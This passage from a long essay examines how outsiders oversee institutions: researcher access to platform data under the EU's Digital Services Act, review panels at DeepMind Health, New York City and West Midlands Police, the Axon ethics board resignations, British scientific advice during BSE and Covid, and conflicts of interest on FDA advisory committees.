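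The replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more posts and also includes comments and view counts. But only academics and nonprofit researchers can apply, which excludes most newsrooms, and a data archive at the University of Michigan reviews their applications. Approved users do much of their analysis in an environment that Meta controls.

In this case official access did displace open access, since Meta withdrew open access as it expanded official access. Approved researchers gained data, but many other people who might have noticed something they missed lost access. Twitter, now X, had ended free access for academics the year before. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to tell whether new protections for teenagers on these platforms work. She belongs to a British taskforce on data access, so she is arguing for her own cause,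 but the difficulty is clear, because a company that promises to limit teenagers' late-night use also holds the records that would show whether it did.

### A legal right to ask

The European Union has tried to give researchers a right to platform data, so that they no longer depend on the platforms' permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives them two routes to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. About 25 services meet that threshold, and they now include ChatGPT, which regulators classed as a search engine because it can search the web, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights.

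| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully in effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides on an application | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Who may apply | Qualified researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organization |
| Examples | Posts that any user can see | Tests of new ranking features, records of posts that users reported |

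To request non-public data, a researcher first uses an EU website to describe the project and the data it needs. She can apply through her own country's regulator, which gives an opinion, or directly to the regulator that will decide. For most of the large platforms, the deciding regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

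The regulator then vets her against the seven criteria listed in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and be able to keep the data secure. She must also show that she needs this data for this period. The research must help people understand systemic risks or the measures against them, and she must publish the results free of charge.

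If she passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it asks, it must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an Irish law firm's guide for clients, adds that the platform can also seek mediation and appeal.

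This puts a public authority between the researcher and the company, which is a large improvement on Social Science One. But the Act doesn't settle what the researcher may ask for, because it never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as ready-made, anonymous statistics. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called those catalogues superficial, so applicants have to guess what exists, whereas the 17 academics at Meta could ask a colleague.

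### X's fine and the first applications

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. A third of the fine was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The other breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of ads (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

The Commission's reasons became public early because Republicans in the US Congress, who call the Act censorship, released the decision. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It assigned three part-time employees to the work, and in May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions but sometimes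 took more than a month to answer theirs, and it steered rejected applicants toward paid access. Any customer could buy equivalent data for $5,000 a month, which makes it hard to believe that X was mainly protecting its users' privacy.

The decision also settled several points of law in researchers' favor, at least for now. A platform may not charge people who want public data, or reject them just because they have no university affiliation or live outside the EU. Its terms of use also may not forbid qualified researchers to collect public posts with their own software, a practice called scraping. This last point is probably the most valuable, because researchers can compare the data they collect themselves with the data the company supplies.

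In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, although a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X got six months to carry it out. The plan includes free access for researchers and faster decisions, and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* reports that an outside auditor will examine the results. X is also asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Researchers' access therefore now depends partly on a transatlantic dispute largely unrelated to research.

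Platforms still differ widely in how often they approve researchers' applications. According to figures Bruns noted in March 2026, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Platforms report such numbers to the EU, and a project at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute separately collects researchers' own accounts of how their applications fared.

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by May 19, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), but Weller said in mid-September that they had approved none. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one rejected application. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the day the website opened, to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The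 Irish regulator rejected them in February on five of the seven criteria. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, though they work full time at universities, because their documents were in a language it does not accept.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that needed their university's lawyers and security staff. They also accept that data about Europe's weak points deserves strict protection. Even so, the public authority that was meant to overcome companies' reluctance turned the team away before TikTok had to raise any objection. A small institution or a campaign group would find the paperwork even harder.

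### Who checks the data

Even a successful applicant will have to trust that the platform has sent all the data it should. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to bar vetted researchers from sharing the data outside their team, so other scientists could not easily repeat the analysis. An omission like the one at Facebook could again go unnoticed.

Several proposals would give this job to a permanent body. A working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network, has called for an independent intermediary between platforms and researchers. In the United States, Persily helped design the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill senators first introduced in 2021. Under the bill, government agencies would approve research projects and compel companies to supply the data. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to get an outside audit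 every year, but the platforms pay for the audits themselves, which creates the same conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

An inspector could check for missing people with little effort by picking ten Facebook users at random, getting their consent and seeing whether their activity was in the records behind the dataset. If the company had left out half of all users, the chance of finding all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The inspector would need to see the records before the company grouped them and added noise, so researchers with only the finished dataset could not do this check themselves. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data to check that a platform is obeying the Act, so a European regulator could probably try this without a new law.

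## Appointed panels in London, New York and Birmingham

An academic who wants platform data must apply again for each new project. A standing panel can follow one organization's work for years if the organization gives it enough access and doesn't abolish it. In London, a panel that oversaw a company's work with hospital records had generous access and could publish freely, but the company could abolish it. New York City's task force on algorithms was established by law, but the city gave it almost no information.

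### DeepMind picks its reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. Streams passed on alerts from a standard National Health Service (NHS) algorithm and did not use machine learning. Separate research projects applied AI to eye scans and cancer treatment.

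DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman chose nine people to review DeepMind Health's work, and they elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as their chair. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually free terms in its first annual report. Members signed no nondisclosure agreement, set their own agenda and could talk to the press at any time. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind raised the budget at their request. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to set up similar panels.

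The money paid for outside reviews. A security firm examined the app and the data center and found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. An ergonomics consultancy found that clinicians could not use the touchscreen in surgical gloves. The panel published these reports alongside its own so that other specialists could judge them. But Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reports that after a year of special access, the panel's members did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to medical records.

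### The Royal Free records

The panel's hardest question was about patient records that DeepMind had received before the panel existed. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, covering five years, so that DeepMind could test Streams. On July 3, 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, ruled that the hospital had broken that law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had not adequately informed patients, who would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The ICO told the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit of it.

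The panel's report came out within days of the ruling. The panel had asked a law firm for an opinion, and the firm concluded that DeepMind was only a "data processor", which handles records on someone else's behalf. The hospital was the "data controller" and bore the legal responsibility. The panel therefore considered any breach a matter for the hospital, whose conduct it had no role in reviewing, and declined to comment further.

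The regulator agreed about who the controller was. But the panel could set its own agenda, so it could have gone beyond the legal question and also asked whether DeepMind should have accepted so many records to test a kidney alert. medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, likened the report to a child who denies everything and says "Ask my mum". The group pointed out that such software could already be tested without confidential records. The panel itself praised DeepMind for later creating simulated patients for testing.

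DeepMind was more critical of itself on this matter than its reviewers were. In its reply to the regulator, DeepMind (2017) admitted that it had not done enough to tell patients and the public about its work. It also cited the panel as a sign of good faith, saying it had invited the reviewers long before any criticism from regulators or the media. It is unclear whether the invitations came first. DeepMind announced the panel when it launched the unit in February 2016, but the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June, two months after *New Scientist* had criticized the Royal Free arrangement. Research Professional News describes the panel as a response to concerns about that project.

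### A promise that Google did not keep

In its second annual report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles for companies that handle health data and asked how DeepMind's health unit intended to make money. Members had seen no sign of a plan to sell data or use it for advertising, but they warned that people would suspect a hidden motive if the company did not explain its plans. They also asked whether DeepMind could keep its promises if Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, ordered otherwise or if the chief executive changed, and they urged DeepMind to find a way to make the promises last.

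King (2018) wrote for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". The company had also tightened the reviewers' terms. Panel members would now receive about £6,000 a year, a DeepMind executive would have the final say on new appointments, and the panel would give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report.

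Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) promised that patient data would stay under the hospitals' control, but did not mention the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind confirmed that the panel would end in its existing form because it was too focused on the UK to suit a global business. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had.

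The company's reason explains why Google might have wanted an additional panel elsewhere, but not why British hospitals that still used Streams should lose theirs. Nobody outside the company could insist on keeping the British panel, because it was based on a short pledge between DeepMind and the panel's members and, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, had no trust fund.

### New York's task force without a list

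New York City's task force began as a much stronger proposal. In August 2017, the city council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing, and to let the public test them. Vacca could not answer residents' questions about the results of such systems. City officials replied that disclosure would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft would have required a public list of systems and a plan for releasing technical information. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) recounts how negotiators then removed every disclosure duty and left only a task force, which the council approved by 47 votes to 0.

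Under Local Law 49 of 2018, the task force was to make recommendations on six matters, including how people could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could detect discrimination, and what information would let the public "meaningfully assess" each system. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed 17 members and three chairs, all three of whom held city posts. The members included academics, advocates and officials from agencies such as the police. The city did not have to follow the recommendations, and it could withhold proprietary information and anything that might compromise public safety.

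Almost a year after the appointments, two members complained to the city council. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, said that despite numerous requests, the city had "not identified even a single system" to the task force. Members had begun developing a standard form for agencies to describe each of their systems, but the city had them abandon it for reasons that remained unclear. The day before the hearing, officials suggested that they might provide two examples at some point.

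At the same hearing, one of the chairs revealed that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for either the task force or the public. The chairs wanted to settle what counted as an automated decision system first. The law's definition was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet with a sum in it, and the members argued for months over a better one. Real examples would have helped them decide which tools mattered, but some members objected that such a broad definition made it hard to pick examples.

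A partial list was not hard to compile. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, published a chart of known systems, based on press reports and other public documents.

The city also cited privacy and security. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these concerns could justify some secrecy, but said that members needed to know basic details of the systems and the specific reason for withholding more to weigh the risks. The task force eventually reviewed four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

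### Two reports on the same task force

The *New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force Report*, published in November 2019, recommended creating a central body to guide agencies and, where the law allowed, publishing information about the most important systems. It offered no new definition because the members had not agreed on one. They also disagreed about whether the central body should have enforcement powers, so the report recommended only the functions that everyone could accept. Because agency officials were among the members, seeking consensus gave the agencies a say in how strict their own oversight would be. The report attributes each position only to "some members" or "other members", so readers cannot tell whether the agencies resisted stricter oversight.

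De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer on the day the report came out. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, dismissed the post as an effort "to seem like they did something", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). She called the task force's report "a disappointment" in PoliticsNY's *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019).

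Richardson edited the shadow report, which a coalition of researchers and civil rights groups wrote before seeing the official one. It collected letters, testimony and other records that were hard to find elsewhere. The official report describes "robust" public engagement and sessions in all five boroughs, but Richardson records that one forum's public comment period ended 30 minutes early, without explanation, after people began to question the task force, and that the task force's website never listed several community meetings.

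AI Now had campaigned for stronger rules and its co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, so it was not a neutral observer. But the official report also supports the central complaint, confirming that the members reviewed only four systems.

This is a very clear case of information starvation. The task force had capable experts, some of whom were willing to criticize the city in public. Nobody had to buy them off, because they lacked the legal power to demand information from agencies. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to give them that power. It would have worked better with a deadline for each request, a duty on agencies to explain any refusal in writing, and an outside arbiter for disputes. The task force also depended on city employees for its research and administration, and the city did not have to respond to its recommendations.

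A week after the official report, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year. It became law in 2022, so the council eventually required much of what it had dropped from Vacca's bill.

### Police predictions in Birmingham

West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in Birmingham in 2019. The committee examines real proposals for data projects, including predictive tools that the force's own data scientists want to build. It advises the chief constable and the commissioner, who are free to disagree. The commissioner's office publishes the committee's minutes and many of the papers that members discuss.

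One early proposal was a model to predict which known offenders would go on to commit more harmful crimes. Members said in 2019 that the proposal left many questions unanswered, including what benefit the model would bring.

In 2020 the committee unanimously refused to support further work, in its existing form, on a system to predict whether someone would commit a first serious offense with a gun or knife within two years. The force was leading the project with money from the Home Office. The developers had found a coding error in the data they used to train the system. *Wired* reported that after they corrected the error, the system's accuracy in the West Midlands fell from as high as 75% to below 20%.

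Police forces rarely publicise tools that fail before anyone uses them. Journalists were able to report this one because the papers were published. But the committee learned of the error from the developers, who had found it themselves. Part-time members who read a force's papers can ask whether anyone has checked the data, but they would struggle to find such a mistake on their own.

The legal scholar Marion Oswald, who chaired the committee, presented it in a 2022 article as a promising first step because it could follow a project from the first idea to operational use. She argued that such advice also needs clear law and scientific standards behind it. Hers is an insider's view, and the minutes alone are not enough to test it, because the advice they record may not have changed what officers did. Outsiders could judge the committee's influence if the chief constable published a reply to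 each recommendation and, later, an account of how officers were using the tool.

### What a resignation tells the public

Panel members can resign if their advice isn't followed. Most of the AI ethics board at Axon, an American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, did so in June 2022. Axon had followed the board's advice in 2019 and kept face recognition off its cameras. In the spring of 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser.

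On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board publicly objected, and Axon paused the project on June 5. The next day nine members announced their resignations, saying they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner.

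The pause came before the resignations, so they did not cause it, though the board's public objection may have helped. But outsiders could learn more from the resignations than from an ordinary critical statement. A panel member can criticize a company and keep her seat, but someone who resigns gives up her access and influence, so she probably thinks that both are worth little. Nine people resigning together is also harder to dismiss as one member's grievance. The public could understand the reason because the members explained the vote and what the company had done next. If confidentiality rules had kept them from mentioning the drones, outsiders would have learned only that some advisers had left.

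Members can resign in protest only once, and the company can then choose their successors. Axon later set up a new advisory body, and the people who had known enough to object to the drones would no longer see the company's next idea before it was public. The outside members of New York's task force faced a similar choice in the spring of 2019. If they had resigned, the city could not have put their names on its report, but they would not have seen even the four systems, and the remaining officials could have written the recommendations alone.

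## British science advice from mad cow disease to Covid

Governments also appoint panels of scientists in emergencies, when mistakes can cost lives and outsiders have little time to check the advice. Britain has held long public inquiries into two such emergencies. Both read private papers and questioned the people who wrote them, so they could tell the experts' mistakes from the politicians'. During the mad cow crisis, ministers repeated the experts' reassuring estimate without the warning that came with it. During the Covid pandemic, ministers said they were following scientific advice that the public could not initially read.

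### The warning that ministers left out

In November 1986, government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in British cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). Cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of infected animals. The Ministry of Agriculture, which looked after both the farming industry and food safety, restricted what its vets could say about the disease in the first half of 1987. Lord Phillips, the judge who later led the BSE inquiry, criticized this secrecy because farmers and vets who knew more would have reported more cases. He also found, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, that officials should have brought in the Department of Health before March 1988.

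That year the ministry set up a working party of four scientists under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. None had active research experience of diseases like BSE, as The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open* points out. They knew that BSE resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep, and that people had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm. They did not know whether BSE would behave the same way, and nobody could find out quickly because such diseases can take many years to cause symptoms.

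In February 1989 the Southwood Working Party reported that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but added that if it was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". To decide on precautions, a government needs to know both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. To take invented numbers, a 2% chance of a disease that kills 10,000 people amounts to 200 deaths on average, and most people would accept some precautions to avoid that.

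In the following years, ministers and officials repeatedly cited Southwood's report as scientific evidence that beef was safe, usually without the warning. In May 1990 a cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might infect other species. The chief veterinary officer, Keith Meldrum, gave his minister the impression that a connection with BSE was unlikely, and Phillips found that he should not have. The government's chief medical officer said that everyone could safely eat beef. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

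On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The government's expert committee thought the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

### What Phillips blamed on whom

Phillips's inquiry opened in March 1998 and published its 16-volume report in October 2000. The Centre for Scientific Archives (2024) notes that every volume mentions Southwood's working party.

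The four scientists made two mistakes. They relied on the comparison with scrapie, though Phillips later concluded that BSE probably had a different origin. That mistake was hard to avoid in 1989. They also advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle organs but did not ask for the same protection for everyone else, even though infected cattle could look healthy at slaughter. A careful reader with no knowledge of brain diseases could have noticed this failure of reasoning. Phillips thought the government should have checked the report for such errors, but officials treated a preliminary judgment by four part-time advisers as settled science.

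The government went further than the working party and banned the riskiest organs from all human food in November 1989. But officials kept saying that the danger was remote, which misled shoppers and gave people little reason to think that the ban mattered. Phillips found that enforcement was less rigorous because people believed the ban was unimportant.

Phillips concluded that the government had not lied about BSE, because it believed what it said. But according to the Health Foundation's summary, he judged that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake and left the public feeling betrayed. Officials had been so afraid of an irrational scare that their approach to the public amounted to what he called "sedation". He recommended that governments take reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks, and be open about those risks.

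He also objected to the way governments drew experts into policy. Ministers got into the habit of asking their permanent BSE committee what to do, and then presented their own decisions as its advice. In March 1996 the committee recommended that meat from cattle over 30 months old should be taken off the bone in licensed plants. The government announced the deboning rule at once but soon replaced it with a ban on selling meat from such cattle for food. Scientists could estimate how much infection deboning would remove, but they had no special knowledge of whether shoppers would accept the meat.

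Phillips exposed these failings years too late to help anyone at the time, and officials did not reliably learn from them. The government created the Food Standards Agency in response to BSE, and Just Food credited it with giving the independent advice that people had lacked in the 1980s. But when foot and mouth disease struck British farms in 2001, the task force handling it overlooked Phillips's recommendations, according to Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist who had helped write them. He feared that the report would become a "£26m doorstop", Just Food reported.

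### "Following the science"

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings scientists together to advise ministers during a crisis. It has no permanent members. For Covid it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer.

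*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examines how SAGE worked. Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants with help from its staff, and Vallance admitted a tendency to pick people already known. Modelers from two London institutions dominated the subgroup that forecast the epidemic. One of its members, Leon Danon of the University of Bristol, thought a wider choice of experts would have made the advice more robust. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, recommends that the government keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls for applicants.

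SAGE first met on January 22, 2020. By established practice, the government would not publish SAGE's minutes until the emergency was over. It released a first batch of scientific papers on March 20, three days before the first lockdown, and the names of participants who agreed to be named on May 4. It did not publish the minutes of the meetings held so far until May 29, more than two months after the lockdown began. Vallance started the process that led to publication, and later said the papers and minutes should have come out from the beginning.

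Ministers said they were "following the science", or something close to it, at 15 of the 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17. The public could not check what the scientists had advised or how far ministers had followed it. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE that held its discussions in public. Susan Michie, a psychologist who advised the government, said that SAGE's secrecy was the main reason the group was formed.

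Ministers had something to gain from appearing alongside scientists, whom the public trusted far more. In Ipsos polls, about six in ten British adults trusted scientists to tell the truth in 1997, the year after the BSE announcement, and about eight in ten did in late 2020. Fewer than one in five trusted government ministers in either year. These figures cannot show how BSE affected trust in scientists, because the series begins after the announcement and Ipsos asked about scientists in general rather than government advisers.

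Hallett found that the slogan blurred the difference between advising and deciding. Ministers also had to weigh jobs, schooling and what the police could enforce, and scientists had no authority to make those choices. Vallance told her that it "elided the advice with the policy". She thinks the slogan may also have contributed to the abuse scientists later received, because it made them look responsible for the rules.

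The four governments of the United Kingdom differed in how much advice they published.

| Advisory group | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| SAGE (UK-wide) | Some papers from March 20, 2020; minutes from May 29 |
| Scotland | Short summaries of meetings from the start; full minutes from November 2; almost none of the group's advice papers |
| Wales | Nearly all documents from May |
| Northern Ireland | No minutes |

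In Northern Ireland, even the ministers who made the decisions did not get the minutes. The chief medical officer and the health department's scientific adviser told them what the experts thought, and Hallett found no evidence that ministers asked to see the papers. The chief medical officer was also a senior manager in the health department, so his advice to other ministers could easily reflect his department's interests. Hallett wants the post to be purely advisory.

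### What nobody asked, and what nobody knew

A panel's advice depends partly on the questions it gets. Officials overwhelmed SAGE's modelers with requests about very specific scenarios, while the behavioral scientists complained that the early questions they received were vague. Nobody told the advisers clearly what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modelers, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether ministers would accept such radical measures. A detailed study would have been most useful in early March 2020.

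The government never sought scientific advice on Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidized restaurant meals in August 2020, according to a BBC report on the inquiry's findings.

SAGE did not advise on economics, and the government had no equivalent body that did. Ministers relied on the Treasury, which did not estimate the overall cost of a lockdown or of going without one. In September 2020 the Treasury briefed the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown, calling the likely economic effects severe, but it did not analyze how a further rise in infections would affect the economy. A month later Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was still writing "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". The government did not publish the economic advice it did receive. Hallett thinks this helped create the impression that science alone was driving decisions, even though economic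 concerns had strongly influenced the easing of restrictions in the summer of 2020.

Early on, the scientists were also short of data. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million for 2019–20 and no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing. On March 12 the government stopped testing people in the community who had only mild symptoms, so official figures missed even more infections. This made it uncertain how fast the virus was spreading and what share of infected people it killed.

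Uncertainty about how fast an epidemic is spreading matters a great deal. A week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.2 (2^(7/6)) if they double every six days, but by about five (2^(7/3)) if they double every three. A government that believes the slower rate when the faster one is true will think it has time to wait.

SAGE's advisers admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how quickly the virus was spreading, according to the BBC. Vallance said they had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Pagel, who was a member of Independent SAGE and had no reason to excuse the government, points out in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that SAGE did not recommend a lockdown until a few days, or at most a week, before March 23, so even ministers who followed its advice exactly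 would not have acted much sooner.

Another argument for waiting was that people would soon tire of restrictions. This idea did not come from SAGE's behavioral scientists. Wood (2020) reported in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* that they did not accept that this "behavioral fatigue" existed. Hallett found that several government teams advised on behavior and that nobody was clearly accountable for the idea. The hundreds of outside scientists who publicly questioned it in March could not look up the evidence behind it because SAGE's papers were still secret.

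In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett sums up the response of the four governments as "too little, too late". She cites modeling that suggests a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. She rejects the claim that the lockdown itself was wrong, because by then all four governments had clear and compelling advice to impose one.

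Some critics think Hallett was too easy on the advisers. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that she did not ask why scientists had left faulty assumptions unchallenged. Carl Heneghan was one of the dissenters whom Johnson consulted in September 2020, so he is also defending his own side in an earlier dispute. Hallett's account of how SAGE recruited people partly answers the complaint, because people who already know one another may well share blind spots.

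### How uncertainty got lost

After each meeting, SAGE's staff wrote up a single agreed view for ministers. The practice dates from a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". One of the modelers estimated that it added at most two days, and it spared ministers from judging between scientists who disagreed. But the minutes contained no minority opinions and only sometimes indicated how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part, thought this steered ministers toward too few options. Whitty and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson in person, but this helped only people who were in the room or had access to notes of the meeting.

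Johnson and many of his ministers struggled to understand those briefings. Vallance wrote in a private diary that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" by a discussion of schools and found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Hallett found that many ministers had particular trouble distinguishing a forecast, which estimates what will happen, from a scenario, which estimates what would happen under certain assumptions. In the fall of 2020, modelers drafted worst-case scenarios in which the government took no countermeasures, and ministers used these to justify the second lockdown. When deaths stayed far below the worst case, newspapers and politicians attacked the modelers as if the scenarios had been forecasts.

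In 2020 ministers left out the assumptions behind an alarming estimate, much as they had dropped the warning from the Southwood report's reassuring one in 1989. Publishing the advice lets outsiders notice such omissions, but only if the document includes the advisers' uncertainty. Hallett thinks the agreed view worked well on balance, but she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and explain where its doubts come from.

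### Whether openness made advisers less frank

Hallett reports no shift towards blander advice after May 2020. One would expect such a shift if Nguyen is right to worry that transparency makes experts keep to what their audience can follow. Most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication, and Whitty told Hallett that it should be the default. The minutes already left out dissent when SAGE's members still expected them to stay secret until the crisis ended. Secrecy did not produce more argument in Northern Ireland either. Hallett found very few people there, if any, who could challenge the advice, though that may have more to do with Northern Ireland's small size than with secrecy.

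This is not a proper test, because nobody compared what scientists said in meetings before and after publication began. Vallance's diary also shows that people write differently in private. He would probably not have called the prime minister "bamboozled" in minutes that anyone could download two weeks later. But that remark was about a politician, and the public mainly needed him to be frank about the virus.

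Openness did expose the advisers themselves to threats and violence. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Strangers threatened to cut the throats of the family of his deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay and received death threats, told the inquiry that she did not know whether she would serve again. These threats may weaken future advice more than any loss of candor, because experts may refuse to join advisory panels.

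Whitty supported publishing the advice but was more cautious about publishing names. Without names, though, nobody can see that a few institutions dominate a panel, or look for conflicts of interest. Hallett recommends that all four governments routinely publish technical advice and minutes in an emergency, including on economics, with exceptions for reasons such as personal safety and national security. She also wants advisers to have paid time and help with their security. The UK government responded in March 2026 and promised to record its progress on a dashboard.

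## American drug and vaccine committees

SAGE gave British ministers one agreed view, but members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote individually, and nearly always in public. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members with and without ties to drug companies. Nobody can measure political influence this way, but its effects on another American committee, which advises on vaccines, are easy to follow because the health secretary replaced every member in 2025 and a judge later ruled on his choices.

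### Company money and committee votes

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug, though it does not have to take their advice. Some of these experts have financial ties, such as shares, consulting work or paid talks, to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) or to its competitors. Two earlier studies, including one that the FDA commissioned in 2009, had found no statistically significant link between such ties and how the experts voted.

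Pham-Kanter (2014), a health policy researcher, used far more data, covering 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no ties to any company the decision could affect with two other groups: members tied only to the sponsor, and members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors.

She reported her results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so someone equally likely to vote either way has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to 1.49, so the chance of a yes becomes 1.49 / 2.49, or about 60%. The last two columns of the table apply her odds ratios and p-values to a question where a member without ties has a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor.

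| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of supporting the sponsor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | – |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 43–64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 51–68% |
| Sponsor only, on its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% | 62–94% |

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later gave similar figures at a conference. According to AJMC, a managed care journal, she said that advising the sponsor or owning a stake in it raised support from 50% to 85%.

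An expert who works for several rivals has less reason to favor any one of them, since approval of one company's drug may hurt another that also pays her. She also depends less on any one client. Companies compete to hire the best specialists, so many ties may partly reflect skill. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises this possibility and uses a statistical model to separate members' skill from their bias. Someone who advises only the sponsor has no rival client to offend. But sponsors may also recruit advisers who already think well of their drugs, and a study of votes cannot measure how much of the difference in voting comes from the money.

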